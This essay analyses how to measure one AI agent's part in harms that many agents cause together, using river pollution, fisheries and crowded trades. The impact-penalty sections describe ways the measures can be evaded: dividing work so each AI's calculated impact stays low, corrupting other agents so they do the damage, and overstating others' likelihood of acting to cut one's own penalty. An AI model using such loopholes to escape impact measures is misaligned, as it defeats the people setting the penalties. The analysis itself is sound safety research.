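# Harms caused by many AI agents together: measuring one agent's part when its removal changes little or nothing

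## Why a with-and-without comparison can miss an agent's part in a harm

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little or no human direction of each step. When many agents act in the same place, they can together cause damage that none of them chose. For example, they can exhaust a fishery, crowd into the same trade or pollute a river. Anyone who has to measure, judge or penalize one agent's part in the damage needs a way to separate that part from the rest.

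The usual way to measure an agent's part in a harm is to compare what actually happened with a baseline, usually the course of events in which the agent does nothing. The agent's but-for effect is the actual harm minus the harm in the baseline, with everything else left to run. The name comes from the law, where one event counts as a cause of another if the second would not have occurred but for the first (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). AI researchers have used the same comparison to design impact penalties, which lower an agent's reward or utility in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. The comparison works tolerably well for an agent acting alone, but it can give badly wrong results when there are several agents.

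### Three versions of a polluted river

The fish in a river die if 15 kg or more of a pollutant enters it. A separate AI agent runs each plant on the bank and decides whether to release the plant's waste. The example adapts Halpern's problem about polluting factories and takes the lethal dose from Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025). The death of the fish counts as a harm of 1.

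- **(a)** Two agents release 20 kg each. Without either one of them, 20 kg still enters the river and the fish still die. Each agent's but-for effect is 0.
- **(b)** Two agents release 10 kg each. Without either one, only 10 kg enters and the fish live. Each agent's but-for effect is 1.
- **(c)** Ten agents release 2 kg each. Without any one of them, 18 kg still enters and the fish still die. Each agent's but-for effect is 0.

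The harm is 1 in all three cases, yet the agents' but-for effects add up to 0 in (a), 2 in (b) and 0 in (c). An agent that releases 20 kg in (a) scores lower than one that releases 10 kg in (b). The total release into the water is 20 kg in both (b) and (c), so splitting the same release among more agents can reduce every score to 0.

The but-for effect correctly shows whether the fish would have lived if this one agent had held back. But reading a 0 to mean that the agent had no part in the harm is a mistake.

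The oddity is clearer when the releases are unequal, because the companies' but-for effects shrink as the fish become easier to kill. In Halpern's own version, company A dumps 100 kg and company B dumps 60 kg. If the lethal dose is 120 kg, both companies have a but-for effect of 1. If it is 80 kg, A still scores 1 but B scores 0, because A's waste would have been enough without B's. If it is 50 kg, both score 0. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause in the 80 kg case, and he is not sure what the right answer is.

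The choice of baseline also matters, because an agent's alternative is sometimes a different action rather than doing nothing. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories each choose a lake for their waste, and the fish die in any lake that two of them choose. If two factories pick Lake B and the third picks Lake A, either of the two could have saved the fish by switching to Lake C, so the sensible comparison is with dumping in another lake.

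A test based on what each agent could have prevented can also miss an agent's part. Jiang and Naumov call an agent counterfactually responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. In version (b) both agents pass this test. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) warns that such cases invite a "circle of blame", in which each factory blames the other. In version (a), where both agents decide at once, neither passes, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. Their test is stricter than the but-for test. If only one of the two agents dumps its 20 kg, its but-for effect is 1, but it does not count as responsible because it could not have guaranteed the fish's survival whatever the other agent did.

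Making the agents act in turn narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The second agent is responsible if it sees the first hold back and dumps anyway, but nobody is responsible if the first agent dumps. Jiang and Naumov therefore add second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is accountable. It falls on the first agent, which could have held back and so made the second answerable for dumping. This identifies someone to hold to account, but it is a less convincing measure of who did what, because both agents released identical amounts and the one that happened to go first gets all of the second-order responsibility.

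### Dependence and production

Version (a) is a case of symmetric overdetermination, in which two or more causes play the same role and each is enough to produce the outcome without the others. In preemption, one cause acts first and the other is only a backup, as when one plant's waste kills every fish before the other plant opens its valve. The but-for effect is also 0 for both plants in that case, so it cannot distinguish the plant that killed the fish from the backup.

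Version (c) does not fit the definition, because 2 kg alone kills nothing. It is closer to a case of the philosopher J. L. Mackie's that Schaffer (2003) discusses in *Overdetermining Causes*. A sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, and a somewhat lighter blow would have flattened it too. The whole blow was more than enough, and any small part of it could have been missing. (The match is not perfect. Schaffer's condition for such cases is that the cause divides into parts each sufficient without the others, and nobody can divide 20 kg into two portions that both reach 15.)

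Whether the agents in (a) and (c) are causes of the death depends on which of two ideas of causation is used. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that ordinary talk conflates them. On the dependence account, a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. On the production account, a cause is something that helped bring about the effect through an actual process, even if the effect would have occurred anyway.

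On the dependence account, neither agent in (a) caused the death, nor did any of the ten in (c); only the releases taken together did. On the production account, all of them are causes, because each plant's pollutant was in the water that poisoned the fish. Hall describes standard overdetermination cases in the same way, as production without dependence.

There are two reasons to look for dependence as well as production. First, production is a yes-or-no matter, so a plant that releases 2 kg and a plant that releases 20 kg both simply count as causes. Hall also finds production harder to analyse than dependence and calls his own proposal speculative. Second, an agent can contribute to a harm without producing it. In Hall's example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have stopped a bombing raid far away. The bombing depends on the pilot's shot, but no physical process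 runs from the shot to the bombs. Likewise, an agent that blocks an alarm that would have closed the plants' valves releases no pollutant, but without it the fish would have lived.

Schaffer argues that each overdetermining cause is a cause individually, whereas the simple counterfactual view implies that they are causes only as a collective. Part of his argument is that each one does what we expect a cause to do. If you know that one well-aimed rock is flying toward a window, you can predict that the window will break. And a vandal who threw one rock can't escape blame by pleading that another arrived at the same instant.

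The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that an overdetermining cause is not really a cause, because a cause must raise the probability of its effect and the other cause has already raised it to 1. Schaffer agrees that an overdetermining cause doesn't raise the probability, but denies that this stops it from being a cause. Suppose a vandal with a weak arm throws a rock at a window, which deters a second vandal with a strong arm from throwing. The first vandal has made the window less likely to break, but if it does break, he still broke it.

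I think Schaffer's example shows that a cause does not always have to raise the probability of its effect. But the example involves preemption, so it does not by itself show that each agent in (a) is a cause.

David Lewis, who founded the modern counterfactual theory of causation, thought such cases elicit no clear judgements and so make poor tests of a theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). A philosopher can leave these cases undecided, but someone who has to set a penalty must decide them.

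Schaffer points out that overdetermination needs no coincidence when something ties the causes together. For example, the two halves of a large rock hit a window at the same time because forces hold the rock in one piece. The encyclopedia describes overdetermination as relatively uncommon, and its example is several assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions have a common reason to act alike, so overdetermination may be a good deal more common among them than among assassins.

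### The impact penalty

The impact penalty goes back at least to Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a safeguard that did not require anyone to list every bad thing a powerful AI might do. Their proposal gives the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is the AI's ordinary goal, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain. The baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through a noisy wire with a tiny chance of failure. Write X for "the AI is on" and ¬X for "the AI is off".

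Every action shifts some atoms, so an exact comparison of the two worlds is hopeless. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world coarsely, through millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of values of these variables, then R is the largest gap in probability that the AI makes to any such set:

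R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

We can apply this to version (a) using one variable, whether the fish die. With the first agent on, 40 kg enters the river and the fish die with probability 1. With the first agent off, the second agent's 20 kg still enters and the fish still die with probability 1. The probability of survival is 0 in both cases, so R = 0 for the first agent. By the same reasoning, R = 0 for the second, so neither agent is penalized for the deaths of the fish.

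If the second agent releases its waste only with probability q, the first agent's R is 1 − q. The first agent's penalty therefore shrinks as it grows more confident that the second will do the damage anyway.

A longer list of variables can help. If it includes the total amount of pollutant in the river, the first agent is certain to raise that total from 20 kg to 40 kg, and R = 1. But continuous quantities have to be sorted into bands, and the result then depends on how wide the bands are. In version (c) one agent raises the total from 18 kg to 20 kg, which doesn't change the variable if a single band covers 15 to 25 kg. With very narrow bands R is 1 again, but it is also 1 for a release of a few grams, because R measures a change in probability, not the size of the release.

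Armstrong and Levinstein want the comparison to ignore small differences. They write that an AI's own electricity consumption cannot be one of the variables, because it is too directly connected with whether the AI is on. The whole county's consumption could be, if the AI's share is likely to disappear in the noise. Ignoring small differences is reasonable for one AI but not for a thousand, as some invented figures show.

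Suppose a county's daily electricity consumption without AIs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the average, and each of a thousand AIs adds 0.01 percent of that average. The variable being measured is whether a day's consumption is more than 5 percent above the old average. With all the AIs off, the probability of that is less than one in a million. With all of them on, average consumption is 10 percent higher and the probability is very nearly 1. Yet turning off any one AI while the rest keep running changes the probability by less than one in ten million. Each AI's penalty on this variable is therefore practically zero, even though together they make a very rare event almost certain.

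Another of their proposals treats an undetectable AI as a low-impact one. They argue by analogy that if nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person's impact was surely low. They measure impact by how much data about the future an ideal observer would need before the evidence favoured "on" over "off", or the reverse, by an expected ratio of more than ten to one. The more data the observer needs, the lower the impact.

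By the county's figures, an observer who has only independent daily readings would need about 23,000 of them (roughly 63 years' worth) to reach that ratio for one AI, but only one reading to reach it for all thousand together. The comparison with the Londoner is not very reassuring either, because countless people who left no record burned the coal that blackened the city's air.

### Low impact apart, high impact together

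Armstrong and Levinstein knew that separate low impacts could combine, and they use this deliberately in one example. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a large impact. So they imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and considers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so a correct x-coordinate has little impact and Alice can supply it. The same holds for Bob and the y-coordinate. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

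They offer this as a way to get a large, desired impact from low-impact systems, and add that it fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other. But the same reasoning would also apply if the joint effect were harmful.

Later, the paper lists the unwanted version as a known risk, that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. It proposes making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and calls this a patch, not a general solution. If indifference means the same as in the laser example, where each agent calculates as though the others were off, the river example shows how much the patch can fix. The table gives R for one agent, with the death of the fish as the only variable.

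| Version | R with the other agents running | R with the other agents assumed off |
|---|---|---|
| (a) two agents, 20 kg each | 0 | 1 |
| (b) two agents, 10 kg each | 1 | 0 |
| (c) ten agents, 2 kg each | 0 | 0 |

The patch makes the comparison work in (a), where each agent's waste is lethal without the other's. But it makes the comparison fail in (b), where, as in the laser example, each half is harmless without the other. It doesn't help in (c), where one agent's 2 kg is too little to kill the fish alone and removing it wouldn't save them.

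### Answering for what other agents do

Both columns of the table hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, but real agents react to each other. Suppose that in version (a) the second agent dumps its waste only because it saw the first one do so. Removing the first agent then prevents both releases, so its but-for effect rises from 0 to 1. The comparison now attributes the whole harm to the first agent, even though the second agent chose to make its own release.

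A designer can accept that result or try to avoid it, and both choices have drawbacks. An agent that is held responsible for everything others do in response to it has a reason to control them. Its safest course may be to keep them from acting at all, which is an alarming thing to encourage when they are people.

To avoid this, the designer can build the others' reactions into the baseline. In that baseline, the first agent does nothing, but the second behaves as if it had seen the first one dump. The second agent's release then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the first agent's effect is 0 again. But the designer has in effect assumed that the others cannot be corrupted. If they can be, an agent can escape its penalty by bribing, threatening or deceiving them into doing the damage.

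A rule that separated manipulation from ordinary influence would avoid the choice, but writing one seems to require value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. One conjecture is that a solution would resemble the Shapley value, which averages how much the harm changes when an agent is added, over every order in which the agents could be added.

### The order of steps

No published standard covers the whole task of measuring one agent's part in a joint harm. The methods that exist come from different fields and answer different questions, and the following order is a practical arrangement of them:

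1. Work out how the harm grows with the number of contributions. The river has a sharp threshold at 15 kg, and many harms do not.
2. Estimate the expected effect of one more contribution, given that an agent rarely knows what the others will do.
3. Test whether an agent contributed in cases where removing it changes nothing.
4. Divide the harm among the agents that contributed.
5. Decide whether to judge each agent separately, or a group, or all copies of one model, as a single unit.
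6. Turn the resulting measure into a penalty that changes what agents do.

An alternative to attributing shares is to limit the total, which here means keeping the pollutant in the river below 15 kg, whoever it comes from.

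## First step: work out how the harm grows with the number of contributions

The harm function gives the total harm for each total of contributions. In the river example, harm jumps once, at 15 kg. Other harms grow steadily, speed up or level off as contributions increase. The function's shape determines whether the agents' but-for effects add up to the whole harm, more than it, or less, so it makes sense to work out the shape before measuring any one agent's part.

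The total is enough to work out the harm when the contributions are interchangeable, like kilograms of the same pollutant. But in Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example, the rule has to depend on which contributions are present, because two x-coordinates could not have aimed the laser.

### Ten identical agents

Suppose ten identical agents together do 100 units of harm, and let H(n) be the harm when n of them act. One agent's but-for effect is then H(10) − H(9). All six functions in the table have H(10) = 100.

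| How the harm grows | H(n) | Harm from one agent alone | But-for effect of each of the ten | Sum of the ten but-for effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10n | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Faster and faster | n² | 1 | 19 | 190 |
| More and more slowly | 20n − n² | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| All at once, at the tenth agent | 0 up to n = 9, then 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All at once, at the eighth agent | 0 up to n = 7, then 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
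| All at once, at the first agent | 100 from n = 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for effect measures only the harm added by the last contribution. When H = n², the ten agents add 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. Since the agents are identical, any of them can count as the last, so each has a but-for effect of 19. When H = 20n − n², the steps run in reverse, from 19 down to 1, so each agent has a but-for effect of 1.

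In general, the but-for effects of n contributions add up to n × [H(n) − H(n − 1)]. This sum equals the total harm, H(n), only if the last contribution adds the average amount, H(n)/n. The sum is too large if the last contribution adds more than that, and too small if it adds less. Many harms grow slowly at first, then speed up and level off, so the same agent doing the same thing can have a large but-for effect in a group of ten and almost none in a group of fifty.

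The three threshold rows correspond to the three versions of the river. In (b) the last agent pushes the total over the threshold. In (c) the first eight agents release 16 kg, so the ninth and tenth only add to the surplus. In (a) one agent is enough to cross the threshold, so overdetermination is the extreme case of a harm that has stopped growing.

The ten but-for effects of 1 in the third row add up to only a tenth of the damage. People are less likely to question these than a but-for effect of 0, because 1 looks like a sound measurement.

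Testing one agent alone leads to the opposite error, underestimating the group's harm. Under H = n², one agent does 1 unit of harm by itself, which suggests that ten would do 10, but ten do 100. If harm begins only with the eighth agent, the test finds none. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. They also warn that errors acceptable in one system could compound across many.

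### Pollution: proportional warming, stepwise damage

Global warming from carbon dioxide nearly fits the proportional row. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, found in its Sixth Assessment Report that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each 1,000 billion tonnes likely adds between 0.27°C and 0.63°C ("likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent), with a best estimate of 0.45°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes from 1850 to 2019, enough for roughly 1.1°C of warming at the best estimate.

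On these figures, a million tonnes adds about 0.00000045°C, whoever emits it. That but-for effect is tiny, but the effects of a million emitters of that size add up to the 0.45°C they cause together. The with-and-without comparison works here, as long as the measure doesn't round such small effects down to 0.

The IPCC illustrates this straight-line relationship only for the years up to 2050 and for positive net emissions, because there is little evidence that the same ratio holds once people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

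Damage also need not grow in proportion to warming. A sea wall keeps a street dry until the water rises above it, so one emitter's contribution to the rise may make no difference to whether the street floods on a given night. The IPCC projects that by 2100, extreme sea levels that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of all tide gauges. It also cannot rule out abrupt changes on a much larger scale, such as strongly increased melting of the Antarctic ice sheet.

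Local pollution also often causes damage in a sudden step, as in the river. Over thousands of rivers or sea walls with different thresholds, the steps may add up to a fairly smooth curve. An analyst can therefore correctly find a threshold in one town and near-proportional damage across a continent.

### Market crowding

A trade becomes crowded when many traders hold the same positions. They may barely affect each other until they all need to sell at once, and then each sale lowers the price for everyone.

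A simplified calculation shows how the harm can accelerate. Ten funds each hold $100 of the same shares and have to sell. Each sale lowers the price by 1 percent of its starting value, and all ten funds receive the final price, which is 10 percent lower. Each fund loses $10, for a total of $100. If one fund had not sold, the other nine would have lost $9 each, for a total of $81. A fund's but-for effect is therefore $19, made up of its own $10 loss and an extra $1 for each of the other nine. These totals match the n² row of the table.

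Something like this seems to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when several hedge funds that trade using quantitative models suffered unprecedented losses. Most of the worst-hit funds were supposed to be market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and bet against others so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of this type that each day buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of about half a percent. In August 2007 it lost 1.16, 2.83 and 2.86 percent on the 7th, 8th and 9th, then gained 5.92 percent on the 10th. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, rose on the 7th and 8th.

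They suggest that at least one large fund or trading desk had to sell its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. Its trades moved prices against everyone with similar holdings. Some funds then hit loss limits that required them to cut back, and their trades moved prices further. On this account, the funds that lost the most were those whose portfolios overlapped most with the first seller's.

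Khandani and Lo call these hypotheses tentative. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data and put the start of the trouble earlier. Their simulations point to a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They think that from 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell made matters worse by withdrawing some of their money.

The same simulated strategy had shown little or no effect in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and forced sales hit funds that traded in debt. Khandani and Lo offer several reasons: fewer firms then ran both kinds of strategy, less money was in this one, and funds may have borrowed less. If crowding was an important part of the difference, then a forced sale does much more harm in a crowded trade, as we would expect if harm accelerates with the number of contributions. But we can't separate the effects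 of crowding and borrowing by comparing two episodes nine years apart.

Harm from crowding can also level off. Suppose an exchange halts trading once prices have fallen by a set amount, and eight sellers are enough to trigger the halt. The ninth and tenth sellers then add nothing to the fall, so their but-for effects are 0.

Central banks now worry that AI systems will crowd markets in this way. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis. In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts could amplify volatility, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

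In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a version of the problem in which traders rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market*, 2026). That same month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered many agents reacting to similar information. The committee's view was that harm could follow even where each system works as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In that case, checking each agent separately for faults would find none.

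These are mostly warnings about the future. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. In an October survey cited by Business Quarter, 22 percent of responding firms had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. St. Clair (2026) found in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders think fully agentic trading is a long way off, although they are not neutral because it could replace them.

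Crowding among hedge funds is already a concern. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets. It cites market intelligence that such funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields by cutting their borrowing.

Why the agents act alike also affects the result of a with-and-without comparison. Lee (2026) lists collusion, market concentration and the use of similar models as proposed sources of correlated AI trading, and studies herding, in which traders ignore their private information and follow the market. If ten agents sell because they all run on the same model, the other nine still sell when one drops out. If they sell because they follow one another, the result also depends on the order in which they sell, since removing the first seller might stop the rest, while removing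 the last would change very little.

### Depletion

With a shared stock that regrows, the harm also depends on time. Suppose a fishery starts with 100 fish, and the fish left after each round of fishing double, up to a limit of 100. Researchers use games like this to test whether AI agents can share a resource. If five agents take 12 fish each, or 60 a round, they leave 40 after the first round, which grow to 80. After the second round they leave 20, which grow to 40. In the third round they take all 40, and no fish are left to reproduce.

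Now suppose one of the agents takes only 10. The five together take 58 a round, the stock goes from 100 to 84 to 52, and it still runs out in the third round. That agent's extra 2 fish a round made no difference to when the fishery collapsed. Yet if all five had taken 10, they would have left 50 fish each round, the stock would have returned to 100, and they could have kept fishing indefinitely.

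The next table gives the result for several catches by one agent while the other four keep taking 12.

| One agent's catch per round | Total catch per round | Stock at the start of each round | Stock runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 100, 80, 40 | round 3 |
| 10 | 58 | 100, 84, 52 | round 3 |
| 9 | 57 | 100, 86, 58, 2 | round 4 |
| 5 | 53 | 100, 94, 82, 58, 10 | round 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 100, 100, 100, … | never |
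| 0 | 48 | 100, 100, 100, … | never |

The agent's measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. A catch of 12 has no effect on when the stock runs out if the alternative is a catch of 10, but it has the whole effect if the alternative is not fishing, because the other four could then have carried on forever. The same is true of each of the five, so their but-for effects under the no-fishing baseline add up to five collapses when only one happened.

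The stock can support a total catch of 50 per round. If the agents take more, the gap between the stock and the level needed to sustain their catch doubles every round. A small reduction by one agent therefore delays collapse only briefly, if at all, but a large enough reduction prevents it.

### Choices that can turn a zero into a positive effect

The analyst has to choose a variable, a time window and a list of contributors, and decide whether to treat the harm as yes-or-no or as an amount. Any of these choices can change a but-for effect from 0 to a positive number.

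If we measure the amount of pollutant instead of fish deaths, each agent's effect in version (c) is 2 kg rather than zero. But the effect of a lone plant on a clean river where every fish survives is also 2 kg, so the amount of pollutant is a less accurate measure of the harm people care about.

**The time window.** The measured effect can depend on how many rounds the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst compares an agent that takes 12 fish with one that takes none. After two rounds, the stock has not run out in either case, so the effect is 0. After three rounds, it has run out only in the case where the agent takes 12 fish, so the effect is 1.

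But a longer window does not always reveal more. The strategy Khandani and Lo simulated lost 6.85 percent over three days but only 0.43 percent over the whole week, so weekly figures would show little of the loss. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the rebound, so the damage to them was lasting.

The scores depend on which contributors the analyst counts and how the analyst groups them. Suppose the analyst of version (c) overlooks two of the ten plants. The recorded total is then 16 kg, and removing any one of the other eight appears to bring it down to 14 kg and save the fish. Each of the eight now scores 1, which is wrong. But a positive score can be correct if the question is different. If one company owns three of the ten plants and the analyst treats them as a single contributor, removing it takes away 6 kg, and the fish would have lived.

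An agent's effect can depend on whether the harm is measured as a yes-or-no outcome or as an amount. An agent that takes 12 fish a round instead of 10 doesn't change the round in which the fishery collapses. But it leaves the group with 40 fish instead of 52 at the start of that round, and it reduces the group's total catch over the three rounds by 8 fish, from 168 to 160.

This much freedom is a problem for anyone setting a penalty. Almost every action changes something, so a determined accuser can find a variable on which an agent scores above 0, and the agent's owner can usually find another on which it scores 0. It is safer to make all four choices before calculating any effects, starting from the harm that someone wants to prevent, and then test whether reasonable alternatives change the result.

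### Finding the shape

The best evidence of how harm grows is the outcome at several total amounts of the contribution. For a pollutant, a laboratory can expose tanks of fish to a range of doses and count the deaths. Climate scientists cannot run that experiment on the planet, but the IPCC compared models with observations, and the proportional relationship between total carbon dioxide emissions and warming appears in both.

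Market records are harder to use because traders tend to sell together after bad news. A chart of losses against the number of sellers therefore mixes the effect of the selling with the effect of the news.

A simulation gets around this because the analyst can switch agents off and leave everything else unchanged. The Bank for International Settlements is building one, Project Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (BIS 2026). Agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. BIS wants to compare them with simpler rule-based agents and find out what makes their behaviour correlated and how far they amplify a shock.

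A harm function estimated by simulating one kind of agent may fail for another. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Language-model agents never did so in that case, but they were unpredictable when conditions were middling.

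If the agents always withdraw together, the simulation shows only the harm when none of them act and the harm when all of them do. To measure the harm when only some act, the experimenter has to force some agents to keep acting.

The analyst can then remove one agent, two at once, three at once and so on, and compare the results. With H = n², removing one agent avoids 19 units of harm and removing two avoids 36, slightly less than twice as much. With H = 20n − n², removing one avoids 1 unit and removing two avoids 4, which is double the sum of the two separate removals. With a threshold at the eighth agent, removing one or two avoids nothing and removing three avoids all 100 units, so an analyst who stops at pairs will wrongly conclude that the agents don't matter.

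An analyst can spot some signs of a wrong harm function without running a simulation. If the agents' but-for effects don't add up to the total harm, the harm isn't proportional to the number of contributions. A matching sum doesn't prove that the harm is proportional, because a curve that speeds up and then levels off can also match at one particular number of agents. If fish die in a river where the recorded waste totals 14 kg, either the threshold is lower than the analyst thought or somebody else is releasing waste.

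Another sign is a run of events that would be practically impossible if the model were right. Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" in August 2007. If daily returns followed a bell curve, even one move of that size would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. A wrong model is a much more likely explanation, and Khandani and Lo note that few people in the industry had realised how crowded these trades had become.

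## Second step: estimate the expected effect of one more contribution

An agent usually has to act before it knows what the others will do. It can't tell whether its own release will kill the fish, but it can estimate how likely that is. The expected marginal effect of a contribution is the average change in harm from adding it, weighted by how likely each situation is. Write n for the number of other agents that contribute, P(n) for the probability of that number, and H for the harm function. The expected marginal effect is then the sum, over every possible n, of

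P(n) × [H(n + 1) − H(n)]

If the harm has a single threshold, the term in square brackets is 0 except at the one value of n where an extra contribution crosses that threshold. The sum then equals the probability that the contribution is pivotal, multiplied by the harm.

### The chance of being pivotal

In version (c) of the river, ten agents can each release 2 kg, and 15 kg kills the fish. One agent is pivotal if exactly seven of the nine others release, because its own 2 kg then raises the total from 14 kg to 16 kg. If each of the others releases independently with probability p, the chance of this is

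36p⁷(1 − p)²

where 36 is the number of ways to pick seven agents out of nine. The death of the fish counts as a harm of 1, so this is also the expected marginal effect.

| Probability p that each other agent releases | Chance that the fish die if this agent releases | Chance that they die if it holds back | Expected marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
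| 0.8 | 0.738 | 0.436 | 0.302 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.775 | 0.172 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When all ten agents release, the average harm per agent is 0.1, but one agent's expected effect can range from almost zero to about three times that. It is highest, at 0.31, when p is 7/9, because the others are then most likely to leave the total just under the threshold. A very small effect can mean either that the fish will almost certainly survive, as at p = 0.3, or that they will almost certainly die, as at p = 0.99.

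The effect falls by a factor of about 50 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent penalized for its expected effect can therefore greatly reduce its penalty by slightly overstating how likely the others are to act, so whoever sets the penalty should estimate p independently.

The score doesn't depend on the outcome. At p = 0.8, an agent that releases its waste has an expected effect of 0.30 whether or not the fish die. The score is therefore good for judging the agent's decision but of little use for establishing what happened in the river.

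The formula also requires the other agents to act independently. If the nine always do the same thing, the number that release is never exactly seven, so the effect is 0. The fifth step covers agents whose choices are correlated.

The estimate is less sensitive to the details when harm grows without a jump. In the crowded trade, the total loss in dollars is the square of the number of funds that sell. If n other funds sell, one more sale adds 2n + 1 dollars, so its expected effect depends only on the expected number of other sellers. With nine other funds, that effect is $10 if each sells with probability 0.5 and $19 if all are certain to sell.

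Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued that a very small chance should not be treated as no chance, using voting as his example. On one estimate, a single vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The better candidate's victory would benefit everyone in the country, so the chance has to be multiplied by the number of Americans. With 200 million Americans, the vote's expected benefit is twice the average person's benefit from that victory, before subtracting the burdens of voting.

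### When the expected effect equals the average effect

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that harms of this kind pose no special problem for consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. If n acts together cause a harm B, and nobody knows which act will trigger it, each act has a 1/n chance of doing so. Its expected harm is therefore B/n, the average harm per act.

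His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed.

Kagan then corrects this first version, because it mistakenly singles out the 25th customer. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them could have prevented the order by not buying one. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have changed the number of orders. Even the 50th buyer, who prompted the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have prompted it instead. (The same is true of the eighth agent to release its waste into the river.) The relevant chance is therefore that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25.

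That chance is 1 in 25 only if the customer considers every total from 50 to 74 equally likely. Kagan states this assumption and thinks it reasonable for someone with no special information.

This works because the steps in the harm function, however uneven, add up to the total harm as contributions increase from none to all. If the agent is equally likely to be at any step, its expected effect is the average step. In the river example, an agent that considers every number of other releases from zero to nine equally likely has an expected effect of exactly 0.1. The result is the same if it considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

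The same reasoning gives a very different result for the thousand AIs in the electricity example. Each AI's effect was practically zero when the other 999 were certain to be running. But an AI that considers every number of others from 0 to 999 equally likely has an expected effect of about a thousandth of the harm.

But the uncertainty has to cover the whole range. If an agent knows that seven, eight or nine others will release, and considers these numbers equally likely, its expected effect is 1/3 rather than 1/10. If it can also rule out seven, its expected effect is 0.

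Kagan accepts this last kind of result. He imagines a caller who proves to a customer that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. The customer's purchase then has an expected effect of 0, and Kagan says a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from indirect effects such as encouraging others. He thinks such calls are rare.

### Buffers and waste

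Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that we often do have information of this kind. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and he prints 20,000 each month. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next. The threshold is precise, but a customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that one more purchase won't cross it.

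If a customer knows that monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. Crossing the threshold adds 5,000 shirts, so the expected effect of one purchase is about 0.00000006 shirts. A customer who faced the same threshold but knew only that the others would buy between 15,000 and 19,999 shirts, with every number equally likely, would get an expected effect of one shirt.

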